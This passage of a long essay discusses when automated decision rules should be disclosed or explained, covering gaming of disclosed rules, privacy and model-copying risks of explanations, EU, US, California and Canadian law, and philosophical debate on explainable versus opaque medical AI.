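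If people had earned the points by taking a budgeting course that made them more likely to repay, the lender could have kept the cutoff at 50 and gained ten good customers.

Cofone and Strandburg argue that a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The measure is an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about.
2. People can change what it measures.
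3. The change costs them less than the favourable decision is worth.
4. The change doesn't make them more deserving.

Much of what a decision-maker might publish fails at least one of these conditions. An applicant can't alter her age or choose the data that trained the model. A model that combines many inputs in complicated ways is also hard to game, because it is unclear which changes would help. Interpretable models lack this protection, which is a real disadvantage.

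### When hiding the rule makes decisions worse

Keeping the rule secret doesn't stop people from trying to work it out. Uber drivers have compared notes online to game the company's system, and Germans have donated their data to a project that tried to reconstruct SCHUFA, a secret credit score. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) prove in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that when people have to guess a rule, even small mistakes in their guesses can greatly increase the decision-maker's errors.

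Suppose our lender keeps its pass mark of 60 secret and everyone believes it is 59, so they are wrong about only one score in a hundred. The good borrowers at 50 to 58 fake just enough to reach 59, the one at 59 does nothing, and the lender refuses all ten. If everyone had believed the mark was 61, those at 51 to 59 would have faked their way to 61 and passed. Only the person at 50 would have been refused, because she would have thought the mark was out of reach.

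Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the decision-maker's error rate when people have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. Here the price is 10 percentage points if people guess 59 and 1 point if they guess 61. They prove that the price is above zero whenever guessing changes the result for a share of people more than twice the error rate under disclosure. Guessing can correct a decision only for people whom the decision-maker would have misjudged under disclosure, so if more than twice that many results change, most of the changes must be for the worse.

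The model assumes that applicants know how difficult each change would be, make the easiest one they think will work, and never become more deserving of a loan as a result. The lender designs its rule as if every applicant knew it. It can't predict what applicants will guess the rule to be; if it could, it could adjust the rule to account for their guesses.

Secrecy can also help. If the lender had kept its original mark of 50 secret and everyone had believed it was 49, the fakers would have stopped at 49 and the lender would have made no mistakes. But if everyone had believed it was 51, the lender would have approved nine bad borrowers. The lender has little control over whether people guess too low or too high.

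Ghalme and colleagues also ran simulations with 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. The simulated applicants tried to learn the rule from a sample of earlier decisions. When the samples were small, hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and the loss was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. With small samples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under full disclosure failed because they had guessed the rule wrongly.

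The simulations also used the site's social network, so people learned from the results of their contacts. One applicant would have got a loan on her true details, but nearly all her contacts had failed, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and failed too. Secrecy therefore does most harm to people who don't know many successful applicants. But the reactions were simulated, and "creditworthy" meant that Prosper had given the person a good risk score, not that they had repaid a loan.

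### When publishing the rule improves prediction

The extra effort in the lender's case was worthless, but publishing a rule can also encourage useful effort. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) models an employer that observes two kinds of facts about applicants. Some, such as training, make people better at the job and are easier for able people to acquire. Others are only correlated with ability. Nobody games the second kind while the rule is secret. Publishing the rule makes those facts useless to the employer, but it can push able people to distinguish themselves through training, and in some cases the employer then predicts ability better than before.

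Suppose 80% of able applicants belong to a chess club and 20% of the others do. An employer that secretly hires club members judges 80% of people correctly. If it announces this rule, everybody joins a club, and membership no longer identifies able applicants. The employer could instead announce that it will hire people who have passed a hard course. If the job is worth 10 to anyone who gets it, and the time and effort of the course are a burden of 6 to able people and 12 to everyone else, only able people will take the course, so the employer will judge everyone correctly.

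But this leaves the applicants worse off. An able person's average gain falls from 8 (0.8 × 10) to 4, and the others' falls from 2 to zero. Wang and colleagues likewise find that disclosure can benefit the firm without benefiting applicants. The result also depends on how much more the course costs the less able. If it cost them only 9, they would take it too, and the employer could not use it to tell the two groups apart.

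Real people may not calculate like this. *From Opacity to Transparency* reports eight studies of job interviews, in which people felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively when an algorithm assessed them than when a human did. Transparency brought stress and deception close to the levels seen with human assessors, whereas people who worry about gaming would expect it to increase deception. However, the AI's scores did not distinguish honest interviewees from deceptive ones, and human assessors who saw the scores relied on them anyway.

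### Whose interests does secrecy protect?

A decision-maker that warns that people will game its system may have other reasons for secrecy that it is unlikely to admit. The system might be biased, or might have been built cheaply or carelessly. Cofone and Strandburg regard public bodies, and some private ones, as agents that are supposed to act for the public but also have their own interests. Companies that claim trade secrecy can have the same mixed motives.

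One proposed test doesn't rely on the decision-maker's word. The decision-maker would have to publish how its decisions are distributed across social groups, and how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly refuses people in each group. These figures are safe to publish because knowing that a lender refuses 20% of good borrowers doesn't help anyone get a loan. If the pattern looked suspicious, the decision-maker would have to justify it or disclose more.

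A good measure makes few errors of either kind in any group. Such measures are usually safe to publish because what makes them accurate also makes them hard to fake. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants staff devoted to community service. Volunteering for ten hours a week over five years is good evidence of devotion, and hardly anyone would do it just to get the job. A single ten-hour stint is easy to fake, but it is poor evidence anyway. They allow for rare exceptions, such as being seen at a gang's secret hideout, which may be excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

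A poor measure wrongly accepts and wrongly refuses many people. It may be acceptable as a rough first cut, but the decision-maker should have to defend it. The risk of gaming is a weak excuse for hiding it, because so many of the people it refuses deserve to pass that someone who games it may well be correcting a mistake. Cofone and Strandburg would usually disclose nearly everything about such a measure.

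Measures of middling quality are the hardest to judge because they are loose enough to game but accurate enough to be worth protecting. For these, the test depends on which errors the system makes. If it already accepts many undeserving people, the decision-maker's fear of gaming is hard to believe, since gaming only produces more of an error the decision-maker tolerates. If it mostly errs by refusing deserving people, the fear is more plausible, but disclosure would also help more people correct mistaken refusals.

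Gaps in error rates between groups are the strongest warning sign. An overall error rate of 10% could hide a rate of 3% for one group and 35% for another. Even so, Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret measure that people could game is sometimes the best available.

The test requires a way to tell which decision each person deserved, and this is hardest for the people a lender refused. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the errors, for example by reviewing a sample of cases more thoroughly, and treat a decision-maker's inability to produce any figures as a warning sign. That seems reasonable for a large lender.

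A more serious problem is that the figures show only how well a measure works while it is secret. Machine learning uses any pattern that helps it predict, including accidental ones like the chess club, so measures that stop being accurate once people learn about them may be more common than the hideout example suggests.

### Tax audits and rules for officials

A tax authority has a better case for secrecy than a lender. Cofone and Strandburg quote Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who think the way an authority selects tax returns for audit may need to be partly opaque to stop cheats from gaming it. Suppose someone could evade $1,000 of tax, but would have to repay it and pay a $5,000 fine if audited. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of an audit, cheating loses her $200 on average (1,000 − 0.2 × 6,000). But if the authority announces that it audits only the fifth of taxpayers who claim the highest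 expenses, everyone who claims less knows they can cheat safely.

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen described a general form of this idea in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). Conduct rules guide the public's behavior, and decision rules guide officials' responses to it. He imagined the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, an arrangement he called acoustic separation. The public might hear that threats are no excuse for committing a crime, while judges hear that they should excuse people who gave in to terrible threats. People would then resist threats as hard as they could, and judges could still be merciful to those who failed.

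Real legal systems can't fully hide from the public the rules that judges apply, and people with good lawyers learn more about those rules than others do. Hiding the rules also means misleading people about their own legal position. Someone who broke the law under threat, and believes that a threat is no excuse, may never mention it in court.

Secret audit selection is easier to defend because it doesn't require misleading anyone. Taxpayers have to declare all their income, and an honest taxpayer can do that without knowing how the authority chooses whom to check. Josef K. and the teachers in Washington, by contrast, didn't know what standard they had to meet. A lender can't keep its scoring rule secret without also hiding the standard applicants have to meet, because the two are the same.

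Secrecy in enforcement can still hide poor performance. Cofone and Strandburg cite a finding that 99.4% to 99.9% of alerts from PredPol, a program that predicts crimes for the police, were false. They argue that police departments complain when such a system misses a crime but not when it wrongly flags one, and that the people it wrongly flags have no say. Publishing the error rate would expose the problem without telling criminals where the police will patrol.

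A tax authority could get similar figures by auditing some returns at random. The results would show how many cheats its secret rule misses, and the authority can announce the random audits because nobody can avoid selection by changing what they report. Random audits alone would also deter cheating, but inspectors would spend much of their time on honest people.

### What explanations give away

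Explanations can reveal personal data. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to find out whether a person's record was in the data used to train a model. If a clinic trained the model on patients with HIV, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Models tend to make more confident predictions for records in their training data, so these records often lie further from the point where the decision would change. A counterfactual explanation shows what change to a record would alter the decision, which reveals this distance and can help an attacker infer whether the record was in the training data.

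In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on a model that used brain recordings to predict whether a person's eyes were open. They trained the model on 45% of 14,980 records and used another 45% to train the attacker's own imitations of it, so that the attacker could study how a model treats records it was and wasn't trained on. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) report that the attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% with them.

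*XposedMIA* (Hamdache, 2026) reports success rates of up to 0.95 for an attack that used a single explanation per person and was calibrated on about 30 records whose membership was known. But the danger varies a lot, and Oksuz and colleagues describe other attacks using counterfactuals that did little better than chance on some data.

Safeguards can reduce the leaks. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image classifiers. Measures such as adding noise to the explanations and trimming extreme values reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Noise might do more harm in a loan decision, where an applicant advised to pay off slightly too little debt would be refused again.

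An explanation can also expose the person it is about. Compared with the average applicant, our original loan applicant lost 20 points for her income and 15 for her debt. Anyone who sees those two numbers, and knows the formula and the averages, can work backwards:

- 2 × (income − 50) = −20, so her income is 40 thousand
- −3 × (debt − 10) = −15, so her debt is 15 thousand

Oksuz and colleagues describe a similar attack on services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM. The attacker first submits made-up cases to learn how explanations relate to inputs, then needs a copy of the victim's explanation. A lender should therefore treat an explanation as carefully as the application.

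Copying a simple model can be even easier. The lender told our applicant that she would have got the loan with 5 thousand less debt or 7.5 thousand more income. So an income of 40 with a debt of 10 is just enough, and so is an income of 47.5 with a debt of 15. If she knows that the lender uses a weighted sum of income and debt, she can draw a line through these two points and work out the lender's whole rule from one refusal letter. The lender approves anyone for whom income − 1.5 × debt is at least 25.

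Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, do something similar for decision trees. Their program starts with an imaginary applicant in the middle of the possible range and requests the smallest change that would reverse the decision. It divides the range at that point and repeats the process in each part, until no change within a part would alter the decision. They prove that the copy is exact if the explanations always give the smallest change. For less neatly structured models, Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment on census data in which a copy made with 1,000 queries agreed with the original about 93% of the time.

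A copy of a decision-making model lets a competitor avoid the cost of developing its own, and lets cheats test their methods on it as often as they like. But not every copy harms the public, since a refused applicant's lawyer could use one to test the lender for discrimination without asking its permission.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct way to deal with gaming is to make the measure harder to fake. If our lender checked applications well enough that worthless effort could add only 2 points, it could publish a pass mark of 52, and only two good borrowers, instead of ten, would have to fake. But a measure that is hard to fake may also be hard to meet. Requiring five years of volunteering, for example, would exclude devoted people who have two jobs or small children.

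Partial disclosure means publishing what people can't exploit and withholding the rest. A lender can safely say what outcome its model predicts, where its data came from and which facts it uses that applicants can't change. Publishing a vague version of the rule is riskier. Announcing that the mark is "a little under 60" could lead people to make the same mistake that shut out ten good borrowers. If the lender has to be vague, it should err on the high side.

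Huang and Grote suggest limiting how many questions each person can ask. This makes complex models harder to copy, but it can't protect a formula that a single explanation letter reveals. Oksuz and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes construct explanations from the decisions alone, so a company that stops giving explanations is not necessarily safe.

A decision-maker can also show everything to an independent auditor and nothing to the public. This can expose discrimination and poor measures without helping cheats or competitors, although Cofone and Strandburg warn that auditors can have interests of their own, depending on who pays them. This approach suits tax audits well, because honest taxpayers don't need to know how the authority selects returns. It helps loan applicants much less, because they need to know the rule to plan.

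## What explanation does the law require, and what may stay secret?

In the European Union, an applicant whom a lender refuses automatically has a right to an explanation, though not usually to the lender's formula. Showing the reasons only to an auditor isn't enough. American lenders must also give refused applicants reasons, but these can be much shorter.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

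The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations in the EU use personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

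Article 15 lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation has made an automated decision of this kind, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law's preamble mentions a right to an explanation, but neither article does. The preamble guides how courts read the law but isn't binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed.

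The leading ruling on this question is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU issued in 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that the logic was a trade secret.

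In 2019 an Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR. The firm had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data had "equal weighting". This was not enough for her to understand how it had reached the score, and the information puzzlingly suggested that her credit standing was very good. The City Council of Vienna then declined to enforce the judgment because it held that the firm had done enough, although the firm had told CK nothing more since losing the case. CK sued again, and the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the firm had to provide.

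### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made and why it came out as it did. Even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

An expert in Vienna had recommended giving CK the formula, the value the firm assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't understand either. It suggested that a national court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.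 An example is "You would have got the loan with 5 thousand less debt".

The word "actually" rules out a respectable reason that merely fits the decision. A lender couldn't cite low income if it had refused the applicant because of their postcode. The Court did not discuss post-hoc methods such as LIME, and a lender might argue that a close approximation of its model describes its principles well enough. A counterfactual would be easier to defend, since the lender can test it on the model.

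If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person asking may see. Austrian law had normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that a country can't settle the question in advance, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. That decision should not leave the person with no information.

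This arrangement is harder to apply to a simple model than to a complex one. Our applicant could reconstruct the lender's whole rule from two counterfactuals, so a judge might be unable to give her useful advice without revealing the formula. The arrangement also relies on people being willing to go to court. CK's dispute was over a phone contract worth €120 a year, but the ruling came more than five years after CK first won, and the case then had to return to Vienna.

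The GDPR may change. According to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the European Commission proposed that Article 22 should no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, but an early draft by the member states dropped this proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the wider reform on 21 October. This position is their starting point for negotiations with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The reform was not yet law in mid-November, so CK's rights under Articles 15 and 22 remain in force.

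### When a human makes the final decision

Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, so a lending decision may fall outside it if a loan officer seriously considers the application himself. But a lender can't always avoid the article by buying a score and having an employee pass it on. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

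The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, goes further. Under *Article 86*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, people can demand an explanation from an organisation that bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, even if a human made the decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

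High-risk uses include analysing CVs and marking school exams (Euronews, 2025), and assessing people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). The Act also lists emergency patient triage. A European hospital that used an opaque system to allocate ventilators, as Danaher's argument would permit, could therefore owe an explanation that it can't give.

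Article 86 does not cover high-risk systems used as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, as the law firm Steptoe notes. EU or national law can create further exceptions. The article also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, takes this to mean that someone who can get an explanation under the GDPR must use the GDPR.

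It is less clear who can use Article 86 now. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. An amendment published that July, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed much of the chapter on high-risk systems. That chapter's main rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the kind of systems Article 86 covers. The amendment did not change or postpone Article 86 itself, which is in a different chapter.

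The right has formally existed since August 2026, but the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply, and the amendment doesn't say whether this is correct.

Under the amended Act, organisations using a high-risk system that was on the market before the new starting date generally have no duties unless its design later changes significantly. If this exemption covers Article 86, as its wording suggests, a bank could keep an old scoring system for years without owing anyone an explanation under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

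BEUC wants official guidelines to tell organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants explanations to help people complain to a regulator, for example by revealing that nobody had supervised the system properly. That would require more than the reasons for one refusal, because an applicant who is told that her debt was too high still doesn't know whether anyone tested the model.

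### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of these rights, but for decades its lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards.

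The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The reasons must be the ones that actually counted in the decision, even if she can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

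With a scoring system, the lender can choose its comparison. The commentary accepts two methods, among others. One compares the applicant with the average of all applicants, and the other compares her with people who only just passed. Our applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, lost 20 points for income and 15 for debt against the average applicant. Suppose that people who only just pass have an average income of 43 and an average debt of 12, which gives a score of 650. Compared with them, she loses:

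- income: 2 × (40 − 43) = −6
- debt: −3 × (15 − 12) = −9

The main reason is now her debt. Because this model has only two inputs, the lender would probably mention both. But if it had 30 inputs and the notice had room for four, the choice of comparison could determine which reasons she saw. A notice based on either comparison would be truthful, but it wouldn't tell her how much debt to pay off.

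Regulation B makes no exception for models that are too complex to understand, so a lender that can't identify the principal reasons for a refusal can't lawfully send the notice. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, proposed amendments that mainly concerned whether lenders should be liable for practices that unintentionally disadvantage some groups. The amendments would not change the duty to give reasons.

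California's regulations on automated decision-making, which took effect in January 2026, give people a broader right to ask how a system processed their data and how the business used the result. The regulations cover significant decisions about jobs, housing, education, healthcare and lending in which software entirely or almost entirely replaces human judgement. Businesses that already use such systems for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. However, much ordinary lending falls outside the rules because California's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law.

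A Californian business can also leave out trade secrets and information that would help people commit fraud or breach its security. Under the GDPR, a company that claims trade secrecy has to show the secret to an authority or a judge. In California, the business initially decides what to withhold, and the person asking for an explanation may never know whether the claim was justified.

### Do these explanations serve the purposes of legal reasons?

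Courts and public bodies gave reasons long before they had software. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes of this practice:

1. It leads to better and fairer decisions, because people who have to give reasons take more care.
2. It supports due process by helping people challenge a decision.
3. It respects human agency, both of the person affected and of the official who decides.
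4. It strengthens the decision-maker's authority, because people accept decisions more readily when they hear reasons.

They argue that explanations of automated decisions mostly fail to serve the first three purposes. A judge who must write an opinion may think more slowly and worry about colleagues' reactions, but a model doesn't change its prediction because another program will explain it afterwards. They say methods such as SHAP do little for due process because they give experts a clue to investigate, which most rejected applicants couldn't use. The applicant's opponent may also have chosen the explanation. They leave open whether a machine could respect someone's agency.

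They think explanations serve the fourth purpose too well. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification, and they note that GPT-4 could write coherent explanations for wrong answers. An explanation can therefore make people accept a decision without making the decision any better or easier to challenge. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, though they admit they offer no alternative.

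The argument is strong against a notice that software writes and nobody checks. It is weaker against the duty the Court of Justice later described, because that duty falls on the company. A company that has to explain what it did must first find out, and may discover a mistake. In CK's case, the demand for an explanation exposed a mismatch between the score the company disclosed and the assessment that lost her the contract. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that explanations might influence a model's designers and users, but they expect the effect to be small. They also point out that the law restrains jurors, who give no reasons, by making them deliberate together.

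### What disclosure gave visa applicants in Canada

Canada requires government departments to publish assessments of the automated systems they use in decisions. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares this paperwork with what applicants wrote online about one such system, which sorts temporary visa applications by complexity. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application, and the system doesn't show them its rules or analysis.

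The assessment had 65 questions about risk, only nine of which allowed a long answer. It rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as little or none. It mentioned tests for bias, but many of the documents supporting such claims were not public. A separate expert review was more informative. It revealed that the system was a decision tree, praised its transparency, and suggested trying more complex models. The immigration department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

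The department could explain the tree to reviewers, but this didn't help applicants much. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 Reddit posts, about 5% of which clearly concerned temporary visas. People compared refusal letters and tried to guess how much money was enough, or whether a US visa would speed things up. One traveller applied for a visa to change planes during a layover of about four hours. He declared C$1,500 for his stay, and the officer refused him partly because his finances were "insufficient". The letter gave a reason and cited the relevant regulation, but his friend still had to ask strangers online whether the amount was too low.

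These posts don't represent all applicants, since people with a straightforward approval have little reason to write one. They also can't show that the algorithm caused the confusion, because a human officer refused the traveller. Publishing the decision tree might not have helped him, since it had no power to refuse him. He needed to know what the officer considered sufficient. Das and colleagues also suggest that people who don't know the criteria may shape or misrepresent their circumstances to fit the rumours, which gives officers more to check.

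### Exceptions and what they imply

None of these laws requires an explanation in every case. In Europe, the right depends on how serious the decision is and how it was made. Governments can restrict it further to protect other people's rights, but under the GDPR any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must preserve the essence of the right. A tax authority could therefore hide how it picks returns to audit, if legislators can show that the secrecy is needed. California's exception for fraud reflects the same concern that people could use an explanation to game the system.

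Lawmakers have been much more willing to let companies keep a method secret than to let them leave its result unexplained. Dun & Bradstreet may be able to keep its formula from CK, but it must give her some explanation. An American lender doesn't have to reveal its scoring model, but it must name the factors that counted most. Under Cofone and Strandburg's test, a company would also have to publish its error rates before it could keep its method secret. The European and American rights to an explanation don't include such figures, so a lender can give every applicant a lawful explanation without showing that its system makes good decisions.

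## Which conditions should decide between an explainable system and an opaque one?

Some philosophers would ask for proof that a system makes good decisions and treat an explanation as optional. Others would base the choice on what the system decides, whether anyone can check its output, or how people use it.

### Tested reliability

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine, tested reliability can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. Theories that seemed to explain a treatment have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

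*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024) credits London with the double standard argument. According to this argument, anyone who wants to forbid software that nobody understands has to explain why doctors may still use drugs that nobody understands. Critics have answered that hidden factors are more likely to distort the evidence for software than the evidence for drugs, and that a doctor can at least say something useful about what led her to a decision.

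London doesn't think a high accuracy score is enough. He wants developers to test a system on the exact task it will perform, using varied data and comparing it with existing care, and to keep checking it afterwards. A 2015 paper by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues shows why the exact task matters. It reported that a neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than other models, but rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have sent home some of the patients in most danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

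London replies that the network correctly predicted who was likely to die given the care that hospitals already provide, and that testing it for the new task would have exposed the problem. That is true, but past records would have been a poor test because they included few asthmatic patients whom hospitals had treated lightly. The hospital might have needed a trial on real patients to find the problem, whereas a doctor could have seen it at a glance in a readable model.

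Buijsman describes a stricter standard of reliability proposed by Durán and Jongsma. They would reject a system that scored people's faces for criminality, even if it did well on a technical test, because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates crime. This standard would rule out some absurd systems, but a decision-maker can't apply it without knowing at least what information a model uses.

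### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the technology that makes it. He asks his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but is happy with "I don't know" when she suddenly starts dancing. Requiring all AI to be explainable would be like requiring children to explain everything they do.

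Such a rule would also block useful systems. One program analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detects 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and does so 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins thinks only its accuracy matters, because if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. But he worries that operators might come to assume that nobody is having a cardiac arrest unless the program detects one.

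When a decision does need an explanation, such as a refused loan, Robbins would not use machine learning. He thinks the explanation is meant to let the person using the system accept, challenge or overrule its output. But that person can judge an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. In that case, he argues, programmers could write those considerations into ordinary software, and machine learning would be unnecessary.

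Babic and colleagues reply that people can agree on what should count without knowing how much weight each factor should get. A law school might decide to consider only college grades and LSAT scores, and still need machine learning to find the combination that best predicts success. Our lender could be sure that income and debt should count, but not know that each thousand of debt should lower the score by 3 points. This answers Robbins, but it supports interpretable models at least as much as opaque ones, since machine learning can also set the weights in a weighted sum.

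It is also hard to say which decisions need reasons. Robbins says software that detects cancerous moles doesn't need to give them, because the only consequence of a positive result is a biopsy. But if the software wrongly clears a mole, the patient may not get a biopsy, and Robbins notes that such software works less well on dark skin.

### Outputs that someone can check

In a later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) asks whether anyone can verify an output independently. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, and an identity card can show whether a facial recognition system named the right person. In a game, the result can show that a move was good. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves looked like a mistake to human experts but turned out to be brilliant.

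Nobody can verify from the outcome that a hiring system picked the best candidate. Even if the new employee does well, someone the system rejected might have done better. The only way to assess such a choice is to examine the considerations behind it.

Robbins concludes that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value, whether or not the output can be checked. A doctor who can order a biopsy gains nothing from learning that the software reacted to the edge of the mole. Where nobody can check the output, the explanation is only a guess from outside the model at the real reason, which might be a combination of facts that acts as a proxy for race without anyone recognising it. He would therefore avoid opaque models where a decision requires reasons.

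This distinction is useful, but it should depend on whether someone will check the output before it does harm, not just on whether someone could. Often people check only one of the two possible answers. Suppose software examines 1,000 moles, 20 of them cancerous, and flags 100, including 18 of the cancers. Biopsies will correct all 82 false alarms, but the other two cancers are among the 900 moles that the software cleared, and nobody is likely to biopsy those.

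Robbins also goes too far when he denies that post-hoc explanations ever have ethical value. A counterfactual explanation led our applicant to discover that the lender had recorded too much debt. The lender had produced the explanation by running the model with different inputs, so it was not a guess about how the model reached its decision.

### Justified but unexplained

Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust an opaque model if it is reliable and its results are justifiable. One of their cases is loosely based on a Stanford University system that uses health records to predict whether a patient will die within 3 to 12 months, so that doctors can offer palliative care. They think an important ethical question is whether to tell the patient. The news could disrupt what remains of her life, and explaining how the software reached its prediction would not make that any easier.

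In their other case, a system decides who receives donated organs, and they care most about whether the resulting pattern of allocation is fair. Understanding the system would not be enough to make it trustworthy. A completely transparent system might weigh all the right factors but also reduce a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. People would trust it less once they understood it.

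Judging the pattern requires comparing who benefits with who loses. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue of 100 people in which the 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, while the 50 Black patients are in their twenties and in good health. If the system puts every white patient ahead of every Black patient, the ranking is hard to justify. In a less extreme example, a hospital treats the sickest people first during a flu outbreak and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white patients. The rule may still be sound if the white patients really are sicker, but the hospital's measure might be missing illness in Black patients, which would undermine the rule.

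The flu example is a problem for their view. The pattern is the same under both accounts, so the hospital has to find out why it arose. If the measure of sickness comes from an opaque model, the hospital must investigate the model or test its patients in some other way. Their ban on considering race also concerns how a system decides, so nobody can confirm compliance just by looking at who received an organ. A justification may require less than a full explanation, but it still requires some knowledge of how the system works.

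Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) argue in *"Just" accuracy?* that procedural fairness requires explainability when AI allocates medical resources. But according to Freyer and colleagues, Rueda's group accepts that large benefits or a lack of alternatives can outweigh this requirement. This seems a better standard for allocating organs than the pattern alone. The mortality prediction is easier to defend if doctors use it only to decide whom to talk to about palliative care, because they can still assess each patient themselves. If an insurer used the same prediction to refuse treatment, the patient would have a much stronger claim to be given reasons.

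Babic and colleagues think the need for a justification depends on the decision. They would not require one for each trade made by a high-speed trading program, but they often would for scarce medical care. For some decisions in between, they would provide one on request, as with an appeal. They want people rather than software to do the moral reasoning. One benefit is that society gets a chance to think about the rule it is following. They admit that some justifications may only placate people.

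### Review by institutions

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that justice requires explainable systems for decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities. He accepts that human reasoning is often opaque. But courts and hospitals have procedures that produce reasons for the decisions fallible people make, and he thinks opaque AI has nothing comparable.

Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that institutions can provide this for medical AI too. Before a doctor uses a new medical product, it may have to pass ethics boards, clinical trials, a safety review and an assessment of whether it is worth the cost. Each step gives people reasons for allowing the product. Da Silva thinks justice requires reasons for permitting a system but does not require an account of how it works.

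Da Silva imagines a tool that has met high standards for a long time in many different populations and produces better results than the average doctor. A SHAP analysis then gives a strange explanation of which inputs mattered. He would investigate further but keep using the tool. This is reasonable if the evidence comes from patients whose doctors used the tool to treat them. If it comes only from past records, the strange explanation might be the only warning of a problem like the one with asthma.

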